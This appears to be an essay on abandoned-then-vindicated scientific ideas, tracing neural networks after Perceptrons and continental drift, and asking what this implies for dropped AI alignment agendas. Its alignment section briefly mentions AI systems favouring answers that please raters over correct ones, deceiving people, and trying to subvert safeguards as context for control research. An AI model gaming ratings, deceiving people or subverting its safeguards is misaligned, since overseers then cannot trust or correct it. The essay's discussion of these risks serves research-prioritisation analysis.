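# Scientific ideas abandoned too early and later vindicated, and what they imply for dropped AI alignment agendas

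## What it means to abandon a scientific idea

Scientific ideas sometimes return after researchers have given them up. The usual examples are neural networks (computer programs in which many simple connected units learn from examples), continental drift (the claim that the continents move over the earth's surface) and Bayesian statistics (which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives). Most specialists turned away from each for years or decades, and each later became part of ordinary science. Historians and philosophers use such cases to study how a research community judges its own ideas. The cases also matter to people who decide where research effort should go in any field that has discarded past work. One such field is AI alignment, the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers or users intend. It is young, has changed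 direction often and has dropped many approaches.

How much it should count against an idea that researchers dropped it depends on why they left. If they left because they thought the idea would fail, there is a case for giving their judgment heavy weight, since they knew its difficulties better than any outsider and would have gained most from its success. But researchers also leave because a grant ended or a neighbouring subject offered quicker results, which has little to do with whether the idea was any good. An observer who sees only that nobody works on the idea any more cannot tell which of these happened.

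### Belief, work and money

In this report, a scientific idea is abandoned when a research community largely stops working on it, whether or not anyone has refuted it. People often confuse this with a loss of belief in the idea or of funding for it, but work, belief and funding can each stop while the other two continue.

Abandoning a scientific idea can mean ceasing to believe it, ceasing to work on it, or ceasing to fund it, and any one of these can happen without the other two. A couple planning to turn their attic into a bedroom may stop believing that the beams will bear the weight, yet carry on clearing and measuring to be sure. They may still believe in the plan and have an approved loan, but do nothing for six years because they had twins. Or the bank may withdraw the loan while they keep building with their savings. A neighbour who notices that the hammering has stopped learns that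 the work has ended, but very little about whether the beams would hold.

Whether belief, work or funding stopped first affects what an outsider can infer from the abandonment of an idea. If researchers stopped believing in the idea before work and funding ended, the abandonment reflects the field's judgement of the evidence, and a newcomer should take it seriously. If a funder withdrew first, it reflects the funder's priorities, which may or may not have rested on a view of the idea. If researchers left because a rival idea looked more rewarding, they were comparing the two ideas at one moment, and that comparison can go out of date when the rival runs into problems or new tools make the old idea easier to test.

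The definition also includes the word "largely" because a few stubborn supporters nearly always remain after an idea is abandoned. How many can remain is a matter of choice, and a different cutoff will give a different count of abandoned ideas.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan introduced the standard terms for the difference between believing a theory and working on it in *Progress and its problems* (1977). Scientists can accept a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, or pursue it, which means working on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) rebuilds the distinction in detail. Acceptance depends on whether a theory has enough evidence for scientists to rely on it, and pursuit depends on whether an idea is promising enough to deserve more effort. Somebody can pursue an idea by stating it more exactly, working out its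 consequences, applying it to new areas or testing it, without believing it or even thinking it probable. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017) describes acceptance as an attitude and pursuit as an activity that uses up time and resources.

It can be reasonable to believe one hypothesis but test a less likely one first, if the less likely one is much quicker to test. Suppose you have lost your keys and think there is an 80 per cent chance that they are at the office, a forty-minute round trip away, and a 20 per cent chance that they are in the coat by the door, which takes ten seconds to check. If you check the coat first, you will still have to go to the office four times out of five, so the search will take about 32 minutes on average. Going to the office first takes at least forty minutes every time, so it makes sense to check the coat first even though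 you believe the keys are at the office.

Besides cost, Nyrup finds another reason to work on an idea you disbelieve. It comes from Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting theories. The claim that all planets move in circles cannot be more probable than the claim that all planets move in ellipses, because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. But the claim about circles is easier to refute, because any orbit that is not an ellipse refutes both claims, while an elongated ellipse refutes only the claim about circles. Popper concluded that scientists should prefer the bolder and less probable claim. This is baffling as advice about what to believe, but Nyrup proposes reading it as advice about what to test first. Read that way, it makes good sense, at least for someone who shares Popper's view that tests teach us only by eliminating errors.

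Some ideas are worth working on even though scientists know they are false. Duerr and Fischer mention the Ising model, a highly simplified picture of a magnet, and Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods segregate. Scientists widely regard both as worth exploring, though nobody accepts either as a description of real magnets or cities. Work on an idea can also produce by-products, such as a better calculation technique, that remain useful if the idea fails.

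Duerr and Fischer combine these reasons in an approach they take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which researchers should weigh a project's expected gain against the effort it requires. In the simplest form, the expected gain is the probability of success multiplied by the value of success. To use invented numbers again, an idea with a 5 per cent chance of being right and a value of 200 if it is right has an expected gain of 10, while a safer rival with a 70 per cent chance and a value of 10 has an expected gain of 7. If both require the same effort, the first idea is the better choice even though it is almost certainly wrong. Duerr and Fischer do not expect real decisions to reduce to such sums. They describe researchers weighing qualities such as explanatory power, simplicity and fit with the data, and informed people can reasonably disagree about the result.

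Disbelief still matters, because the value of success is multiplied by its probability, and when that probability is low enough, no plausible value can make up for it. Nyrup likewise keeps plausibility as one consideration among several. The people who estimate the value of an unlikely idea also often want funding to work on it, which could bias their estimates. Duerr and Fischer ask for competent and impartial assessors. This requirement is sensible but hard to meet in a small field, where the people who know an idea well are mostly its supporters or former supporters.

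According to von Eckardt's (1990) *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan held that scientists may rationally pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals, where progress means solving problems more effectively over time. Von Eckardt criticises this rule with the disputes over cognitive science in mind. Duerr and Fischer object that slow progress may show only that few people are working on a tradition, because most of their colleagues have chosen more fashionable topics.

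That objection seems close to fatal for abandoned ideas. Once everybody has left, an idea makes no progress because nobody is using it to solve problems, so abandoning it is justified under Laudan's rule whatever the reason people left. Progress per researcher would be a fairer measure, since it would distinguish an idea that stalled while many people were working on it from one that stalled when they left. But that measure is undefined for an idea nobody works on. In that case, one has to go back to the record of the last years of work and see what people were finding when they stopped.

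### Dropped ideas and ideas nobody noticed

An idea can also lie idle because no one ever took it up. It may look the same as an abandoned idea, since no one is working on either, but an idea has been abandoned only if people tried it and then chose to work on something else.

If nobody read about an idea, its neglect is weak evidence about its quality, because no one judged it. When people worked on an idea and then left, they made some kind of judgement, even if money or fashion influenced it. Unlike an unnoticed idea, a dropped one also leaves behind partial results, known obstacles, and perhaps a few people who remember how to do the work.

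The difference between an idea that was dropped and one that was never taken up matters for any estimate of how often neglected ideas eventually succeed. Researchers who study citations use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that is hardly cited for years and then cited heavily. Such papers are fairly easy to find in a database, but they are an unreliable guide to the fate of dropped ideas, because a paper can go uncited without anyone ever having taken up its idea. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 neglected ideas never had a following and 100 had one and lost it, and that 45 of the 900 and 1 of the 100 eventually succeed. The success rate is then 4.6 per cent for all the ideas together and 1 per cent for the dropped ones. These numbers are invented, and the true gap might run the other way, because an idea that once attracted a following has at least passed somebody's first inspection. In either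 case, the pooled rate would mislead someone trying to judge a dropped idea's chances.

The border is not sharp. Specialists may read a paper, think it hopeless and say nothing, and from outside their verdict looks like inattention.

### AI alignment and its agendas

Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts very many internal numbers, over many examples, until the outputs score well on some measure. A system can score well without doing what its developers intended. If people rate its answers, for instance, it may learn to favour answers that please the raters over correct ones. The problem gets harder when systems do work that people cannot easily check.

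An alignment agenda is a line of research on some part of the alignment problem. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a list by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, includes value learning (teaching a model objectives that match human ones) and scalable oversight (keeping a system aligned where people cannot directly evaluate its work). Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained model is computing internally. Control researchers assume that a system may be trying to subvert its safeguards and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

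An agenda is looser than a theory. *Methodology*, a page documenting the 2025 edition of a yearly survey of the field, treats an agenda as work that spans many papers and organisations and is linked by similar methods, similar aims or who works with whom. An agenda as a whole is therefore not true or false in the way its underlying assumptions are, and researchers often leave those assumptions unstated. The survey's 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, had to supply the assumptions behind the most common approach, which adjusts a trained model by rewarding better outputs. Its guesses included that progress will be fairly smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. The review adds that its compilers had not seen any of the listed groups state the reasoning. If one of those groups stopped this work, an outsider would struggle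 to say which belief, if any, it had given up.

The compilers roughly estimate that in 2023 about 1,000 people worked on that common approach and one person worked on each of the smallest agendas. A one-person agenda ends when that person changes jobs. Such an ending doesn't seem to be a research community's judgment of the idea, but the agenda disappears from a list of live agendas just as it would if fifty people had abandoned it.

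The 2023 survey opens with the complaint that the field has "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost no mechanism that stops it from losing ground it has gained. Its members, by this account, have no shared knowledge of who is doing what, what others have abandoned and why, or which agendas live on under new names. One of the compilers adds that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. That is one person's impression, in a document whose compilers warn that it probably contains errors, but he had just spent a lot of time listing the live agendas. A field that replaces all its agendas in five years without recording why will find it hard to learn from the ones it dropped. The survey could not fill this gap, because it included only agendas that he had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on.

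Personal memory is a poor substitute for a written record in a fast-growing field. *Methodology* puts the growth at around 20 per cent a year. If that pace held for five years, at least three in five of the people now in the field joined in that time, and most of them never saw the older agendas being pursued.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in the series, also tracks work that did not succeed. According to *Methodology*, the compilers put agendas they knew to be inactive in a section called the "Graveyard", separate from those that merely had no public output that year, and in most cases they checked with the people involved. This distinction was not possible in the earlier list. However, the categories are specific to each year, and the compilers split some agendas and merged others, so an agenda that disappears between editions may only have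 been recategorized. Unless an entry also records why the work ended, readers will have to ask the researchers whether they stopped believing in the idea or lost their funding.

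## Abandonment: neural networks after Perceptrons

Neural networks are probably the best-known case of researchers dropping an idea and later returning to it. The usual account describes real events but gets the timing of the decline wrong, which also makes much of its explanation wrong. In that account, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced a learning machine called the perceptron in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book which proved that the machine could not do certain simple tasks. It says that researchers then abandoned neural networks until a new training method revived them in the 1980s.

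Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, read the technical papers and interviewed many of the people involved, some during a 1989 trip to the United States. They were recalling events more than twenty years old, so the dates they gave need checking against the papers where possible.

### The perceptron and the exclusive-or problem

The basic unit of a perceptron takes several inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If the sum is above the threshold the unit outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and a threshold θ, the output is 1 exactly when

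w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ.

If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit computes the logical function "and", because the sum passes 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. A training procedure can set the weights automatically by showing the unit examples and adjusting the weights after each wrong answer. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gets every example right, the procedure will reach such a set after a finite number of corrections.

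His first machine, the Mark 1, had a 20-by-20 grid of sensors, which he called a retina. Fixed wires ran from the sensors to 512 "association units", and adjustable connections ran from those to eight output units, so only one layer of weights could be trained. The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the work and announced it at a press conference in July 1958. A simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

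Rosenblatt's theorem applies only if suitable weights exist, and for some tasks they don't. The standard example is "exclusive-or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A single unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

- inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ
- inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ
- inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ
- inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions.

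Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. This unit can be set to switch on only when both inputs are 1, and then to send −2 to the output unit. The output unit also receives each input with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. A single active input gives a sum of 1, which passes the threshold, while two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which does not.

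Specialists knew all this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, and added that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. The obstacle, he wrote, was that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers. Rosenblatt's 1962 list of fifteen open problems included training the earlier connections and separating a figure from its background. He counted the second among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

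### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

*Perceptrons* analysed machines with one layer of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert also assumed that each association unit depends on only a small part of the retina. This restriction captures the appeal of such a machine, in which many units do small local computations at the same time and a simple vote combines the results. They defined the "order" of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points that any association unit depends on, and asked what order various tasks require.

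Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity (whether the number of active points is odd or even) requires at least one association unit that looks at the entire retina. With only two points, parity is exclusive-or. They also proved that for connectedness (whether the active points form a single joined figure), the number of points that some unit must look at grows without limit as the retina grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to look at many hundreds of points each, so they could hardly be called local.

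They gave a simpler proof for perceptrons whose association units each see only a small circle of the retina. Take a long figure in two separate pieces, and suppose that changing either end would join the pieces but changing both would leave the figure in pieces. No unit can see both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the weighted sum add. Let S be the original figure's weighted sum minus the threshold, so that S ≤ 0, and let the change at the left end add a and the change at the right end add b. The perceptron classifies the two joined figures correctly only if S + a > 0 and S + b > 0, so a and b must both be positive. But then S + a + b > 0, and the perceptron wrongly reports that the figure with both changes is connected. The contradiction is the same as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

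These proofs are correct, but they cover only networks with one trainable layer. The book has just a few sentences on networks with several. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these, and reported "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful learning theorem.

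David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast regarded the single-layer machine as typical, and that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. This is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception but not as a useful machine, especially since, as Minsky and Papert pointed out, an ordinary computer program handles both parity and connectedness easily. Block could only say that the possibilities of multilayer networks were mostly unexplored. Both his claim and the "sterile" judgement were guesses about the unsolved problem of how to train such networks.

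### Who stopped, and when

By the time the book appeared, two of the three main American groups had already left the subject.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had built a network machine called the Madaline. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised a rule for training a single layer, the least-mean-squares algorithm, which changes the weights to reduce the squared difference between the actual and the desired output. In 1962 Widrow reported a procedure for two layers that had succeeded in small experiments, but he had no guarantee that it would work and could not turn it into a general method. He told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile the single-layer rule proved excellent for antennas that tune out interference, and the group moved to that work.

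Widrow placed the turning point at Hoff's departure for Intel in 1965 or 1966. Intel was founded in 1968, so part of his recollection is wrong, but the group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967, which is consistent with a change of direction in the mid-1960s. Engineers later used the same rule in telephone modems and echo cancellers, so a network with one trainable unit became a commercial success while hardly anyone was working on larger ones.

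The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a machine called Minos, ran short of money and ideas at about the same time. Charles Rosen, one of its leaders, recalled that each small advance was getting harder. His colleague Nils Nilsson dated the decision to stop working on neural networks to 1965 or 1966, and said he still expected them to be of some use in the future. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it the programming language LISP, and went on to build a mobile robot called Shakey. Shakey belonged to symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Rosen took eighteen months to two years to win funding for the robot from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

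Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, but he could not get as much funding as he wanted. In his last years he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, whose equipment filled a large room at Cornell. Marvin Denicoff, who helped run funding programmes at the ONR, recalled that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" *Perceptrons* came out. After Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, his Cornell colleague Richard O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited its research spending to work of direct military relevance. Neither man blamed *Perceptrons* for the lack of money, but their accounts differ on how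 much Rosenblatt had, possibly because O'Brien was counting grants for his other projects, which included experiments on memory in rats.

### Did the book kill the field?

In a 1981 profile by Jeremy Bernstein, Minsky said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". The Widrow and SRI groups had left the subject three years before the book was published, which counts heavily against his claim. Both groups also said that they had failed to solve the problem of training multilayer networks, which they had learned from their own experiments.

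Funding was also moving toward symbolic AI, which ARPA, by far the richest sponsor, had chosen. Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, adds that symbolic programs were producing results that network researchers could not match. One program, STUDENT, solved algebra problems stated in a restricted form of English. Minsky claimed that it understood the language, which now looks like an overstatement. Still, symbolic AI's demonstrations gave a programme manager comparing the two approaches in the late 1960s some reason to prefer it.

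Minsky and Papert's case was circulating long before they published it, so the book was still more than a late commentary on a decline that had other causes. Minsky and Rosenblatt had argued in public at conferences since the late 1950s, and Minsky and Papert began their project in about 1963. Minsky had also been a consultant to the SRI group, and Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". We can't tell from recollections how much this mattered compared with the technical failures, and former network researchers had an obvious motive to remember Minsky as an enemy.

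The book probably did more to keep people away from neural networks than to make researchers leave. It gave researchers who had already left, and people deciding what to fund, a mathematical reason to stay away. Many readers thought its theorems about single-layer networks applied to all neural networks. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later complained of "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

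Olazaran draws a stronger conclusion, that nothing in the technical arguments compelled researchers to abandon the approach and that the side with more allies and resources won. He is right about extending the argument from one layer to many, which no proof supported. But capable people at Stanford and SRI had tried to solve the multilayer problem for several years, and their failure was evidence too. It was a good reason to refuse Rosenblatt a large machine, but a much weaker reason for almost everyone in American AI to stop thinking about how to train a hidden layer. That work needed only a few people and little equipment, and everybody agreed it would be valuable if it succeeded.

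### The researchers who carried on

Neural network research shrank in the 1970s but did not stop. The people who remained mostly worked in psychology or neuroscience, where nobody expected them to build intelligent machines. James Anderson in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland worked on associative memory, in which a network stores patterns across its connections and retrieves one when given a related cue. Grossberg studied networks that learn to sort inputs into categories without being given the correct answers. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how connections between two sheets of nerve cells organise themselves into an orderly map, and Kohonen developed a learning algorithm from that idea in the early 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton, in Britain, wrote about how an image's many local features can jointly determine its interpretation.

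Neural network research was noticeably stronger in Europe than in the United States during this period. Sir James Lighthill's 1973 review of British AI research gave work related to the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI. The verdict against neural networks that the American AI community treated as settled therefore had less force in other countries and departments. This is one reason there were still researchers to revive the subject.

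Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, devised a way to calculate how each internal part of a complicated system contributes to its final error, which was the missing step in training hidden layers. By his own account, he presented the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, without success. His thesis committee thought the application to networks too slight for a doctorate, so he applied the method to political forecasting and submitted the thesis in 1974. A request for funds to try it on networks failed in the early 1980s.

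Unrecognised inventors' stories deserve some caution, but Minsky confirmed the main points of this one. When asked about research funding in the 1960s, he brought up the episode unprompted, though he struggled to recall the inventor's name until Olazaran supplied it. He said he had thought the idea trivial and impractical because such methods learn slowly and tend to get stuck.

### Back-propagation and the revival

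A method called back-propagation eventually solved the problem. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986 in the form that caught on.

The early units were part of the difficulty. Their output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually changes nothing, and a training procedure gets no hint whether it is moving in the right direction. Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. If "net" is the weighted sum arriving at a unit, its output is

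o = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·net)),

where k is a positive constant that sets how steep the curve is. The slope of this curve at any point is k·o(1 − o), which is easy to compute. Now every small change in a weight produces a small change in the final error, and calculus gives its size.

Training on one example then proceeds as follows. The network computes its outputs, layer by layer, from the inputs forward. The procedure compares each output o with its target t and calculates an error signal for that output unit:

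δ = k·o(1 − o)(t − o).

A hidden unit has no target of its own, and this had defeated everyone in the 1960s. Back-propagation assigns it a share of the blame for the errors of the units it feeds. The procedure multiplies the error signal of each of those units by the weight of the connection leading to it, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve:

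δ(hidden) = k·o(1 − o) × Σ(δ of each unit it feeds × connecting weight).

Finally, the procedure changes every weight by the product of a small constant, the receiving unit's error signal and the sending unit's output. For example, with k = 1, suppose that an output unit gives 0.5 when the target is 1. Its error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A hidden unit that also outputs 0.5 and connects to it with a weight of 2 receives the signal 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.125 × 2 = 0.0625. This signal is positive, so the procedure strengthens the connections from the hidden unit's active inputs. The backward calculation takes about as much computation as the forward one, and it extends to any number of layers.

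Little about backpropagation was new in 1986. Rosenblatt had used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 for a scheme he could not make work in general, and control engineers had used similar mathematics in the 1960s. David Parker and Yann le Cun independently arrived at similar methods in the mid-1980s. Rumelhart said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publication.

By then a community had formed that could take the method up. Hinton and Anderson organised a meeting near San Diego in 1979 for people who, in Anderson's words, "were doing similar things but they weren't in communication". In 1981 a group formed around Rumelhart and called itself Parallel Distributed Processing. It met with a few outsiders about once a year until 1984, and one of them, Jerome Feldman, called these gatherings a kind of revolutionary cell. In 1985 Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David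 Ackley published another method for training hidden units, the Boltzmann machine, and in 1986 the group published the two volumes that made neural networks a central topic in the study of mind and machine intelligence. Cheaper computing helped, as did growing interest in parallel machines and symbolic AI's difficulty with speech and pattern recognition.

Rumelhart and his colleagues said they had answered the challenge in *Perceptrons*. Their network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations of its examples, and parity for four inputs after 45,200. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert replied that nobody could tell whether 45,200 was a good result without a theory of why the procedure needed so many presentations. Their objection was reasonable, because back-propagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's and can settle on weights that are better than all nearby alternatives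 but still wrong. The revival left their theorems intact and did not supply the powerful learning theorem they had mentioned, but it did refute their judgement that the multilayer extension was sterile.

### Papert's reply, and a history that changed with the outcome

In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert tells the history as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, compete for money from "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name). The artificial sister sends two huntsmen, Papert and Minsky, to kill the natural one, Snow White. They bring back a pig's heart instead, meaning that their proof covered much less than people believed.

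He then answers the charge seriously. He admits "some hostility" and says he was partly motivated by a belief that misleading applications were wasting funds and research effort. But he maintains that the main purpose was to find out which tasks are easy or hard for a given kind of machine, and that more than half of the book reports things perceptrons can do. He blames the wider reading of the book on the culture of AI, in which researchers wanted a single mechanism for all intelligence and so treated any account of an approach's limits as grounds for abandoning it.

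The reply describes the theorems fairly, and the book's subtitle, *An Introduction to Computational Geometry*, supports his description of its method. The reply is harder to reconcile with the 1981 profile, in which Bernstein wrote that the pair had set out to "kill the perceptron", or at least establish its limitations, and that Minsky regarded this as a social service to the field. In that interview Minsky also regretted having been too thorough, because the book left students no easy problems.

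Olazaran connects the difference in tone with the change in neural networks' fortunes. In 1981 they were still out of favour, and credit for ending research on them was worth having. By 1988 they were fashionable again, and Papert and Minsky had reason to emphasise how little they had proved. A conference report from that year describes Minsky as regretting the book's chilling effect. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) uses "official-history mode" for roughly the version of the dispute that newcomers learn, and "research-area mode" for roughly the argument as specialists had it. In the official version, the book was treated first as proof that networks were hopeless and later as the misjudgement that held them back. Specialists had argued all along about how widely the theorems applied.

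The connectionists who prevailed in the 1980s also rewrote some of the history. Berkeley finds that the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes made inaccurate claims about how their networks related to those in *Perceptrons*, and that the standard history cast Minsky as a villain while leaving out his own work on networks. Minsky had helped build a network learning machine in 1951, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, and published a theorem about neural nets as late as 1972. But Berkeley goes too far when he calls the antagonism between the two camps mostly a recent invention. Rosenblatt wrote about the extent of the controversy in 1962, and Papert himself admitted to hostility.

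### Would the hardware have allowed it sooner?

The main reason to doubt that the abandonment delayed progress by fifteen or twenty years is that the computers of the time could not have run useful networks. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the ONR and had no quarrel with him, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt lived in the wrong period and that a large machine would have been pointless. Minsky thought that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for back-propagation.

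Seymour Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons* with Marvin Minsky, later wrote that the celebrated demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small computers and that researchers could have done them in 1970 "with ease". He meant to belittle them as toys, but if he was right, slow hardware cannot explain why nobody demonstrated the method earlier.

A rough count supports him. The exclusive-or network has seven adjustable numbers, so each of the 2,232 presentations takes perhaps a hundred arithmetic operations, for a total of about 220,000. The IBM 704 on which Rosenblatt simulated his perceptron in 1958 could do thousands of operations a second and would have finished in about a minute. Four-input parity might have taken an hour.

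A useful network would have been expensive to train in 1969. Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen about tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, the same computation cost about 2,500 times as much in 1969 as in 1986, so a hypothetical training run that used $100 of computing in 1986 would have cost about $250,000 in 1969. That is at least five times what Denicoff remembered the ONR being able to offer, but ARPA could have afforded it. Researchers at ARPA-funded centres also had by far the best access to large computers, and nearly all of them worked on symbolic AI, so the hardware limit was partly a result of funding decisions.

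The objection rules out powerful neural networks in the 1970s, even without Minsky and Papert's criticism. But it leaves open whether the field could have had a working method for training hidden layers about a decade earlier, gained some experience with it, and been ready when computing became cheap. Werbos had the mathematics by 1974, but the researchers who could use it did not have their own version until 1986. A few modest grants, similar to those a Canadian programme provided in the 2000s after interest in neural networks had fallen again, would have been enough to keep researchers on the problem. Nobody can show that those researchers would have found the method, or recognised it when Werbos, then a Harvard student, brought it to them.

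## Prematurity: the rejection of continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Geologists argued about the idea through the 1920s, then most stopped working on it. By the end of the 1970s, most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, which includes Wegener's central claim. People often say that geologists rejected drift prematurely, but they mean different things by this, and not all of them are true.

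### What "premature" can mean

Rejecting an idea was premature by a hindsight test if the idea later proved right, and by an evidence test if it still deserved work given what scientists knew at the time. If you leave your umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 5 per cent chance of rain, and you get soaked, your choice was wrong by the hindsight test but sensible by the evidence test. Leaving it at home despite a 90 per cent chance of rain would be foolish by the evidence test, even if the day stayed dry and the choice proved right in hindsight.

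Only the evidence test can guide a decision, because later evidence is not yet available. Premature abandonment is therefore best defined as dropping an idea that still deserved some work given the evidence at the time. In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer (2026) similarly distinguishes between the value researchers can expect from a project before they start and the value it turns out to have. He adds that a project's track record can help with forecasts, but that judging past efforts by present standards risks anachronism.

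In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent used "premature" in another sense. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Geneticists knew about the finding but could do little with it, because most of them thought DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, which would make it too uniform to carry such information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published further evidence of DNA's role in 1952, geneticists could make sense of it, and opinion changed within months.

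A claim can be premature in Stent's sense and also false. He applied the word to reports that an untrained animal could acquire a memory from an injection of tissue extract from a trained one. Other laboratories were finding these experiments hard to repeat, but Stent thought neurophysiologists had good reason not to check the reports even if they were right, because nothing known about the brain could explain the result. According to the UC Press page for *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book on his idea, he thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore such hypotheses. So calling a discovery premature in Stent's sense largely excuses the people who neglected it, while calling an abandonment premature criticises the people who gave up the idea.

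### Wegener's evidence

Wegener presented his idea of continental drift in a lecture in Frankfurt in January 1912, published it as a book in 1915 and revised the book until 1929, the year before he died on an expedition in Greenland. He argued that all the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, which had broken up.

The coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and so do many of the rocks and mountain belts that reach them. Wegener compared this to reassembling a torn newspaper by its edges and then finding that the lines of print run straight across. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, have been found only in South America and southern Africa. Evidence of past climates also didn't fit the continents' present positions, with traces of ice sheets in India and coal from lush forests in the Arctic.

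Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea of continental drift back to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and flood had torn America away from Europe and Africa. The American geologist Frank Taylor published a version in 1910. But Wegener argued the case far more fully than most of his predecessors.

Continental drift had two rival theories, contractionism and permanentism. Contractionists held that the earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its crust wrinkled into mountains like the skin of a baked apple and parts of former continents sank. Permanentists held that the continents and oceans had always been roughly where they are. To explain the matching fossils, supporters of both theories proposed that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk.

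Wegener had a good objection to the land bridges. Geologists had come to accept isostasy, the principle that continents are made of relatively light rock and float on denser rock below. A bridge of light rock could no more sink to the bottom of the ocean than a plank could sink to the bottom of a pond. The discovery of radioactivity had also weakened contractionism, because radioactive rocks produce heat, so the earth might not be cooling as contractionists assumed.

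### The missing force and the Greenland measurement

Wegener could not convincingly explain what moved the continents. He suggested two forces. One was the "pole-flight" force, which comes from the earth's rotation and slightly flattened shape and pushes floating blocks towards the equator. The other was the tidal pull of the moon and sun, which he thought might drag the continents westward.

The pole-flight and tidal forces both exist, but they are tiny. The pole-flight force on a continent is at most a few millionths of its weight. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in the 1920s that both forces were far too weak to push up mountain ranges, and that a tidal force strong enough to do it would stop the earth's rotation within about a year. Critics also found a contradiction in Wegener's account. He said that the continents ploughed through the ocean floor and that its resistance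 crumpled their front edges into mountains, such as the Andes. The floor therefore had to be weak enough to let a continent through but strong enough to buckle the continent's edge.

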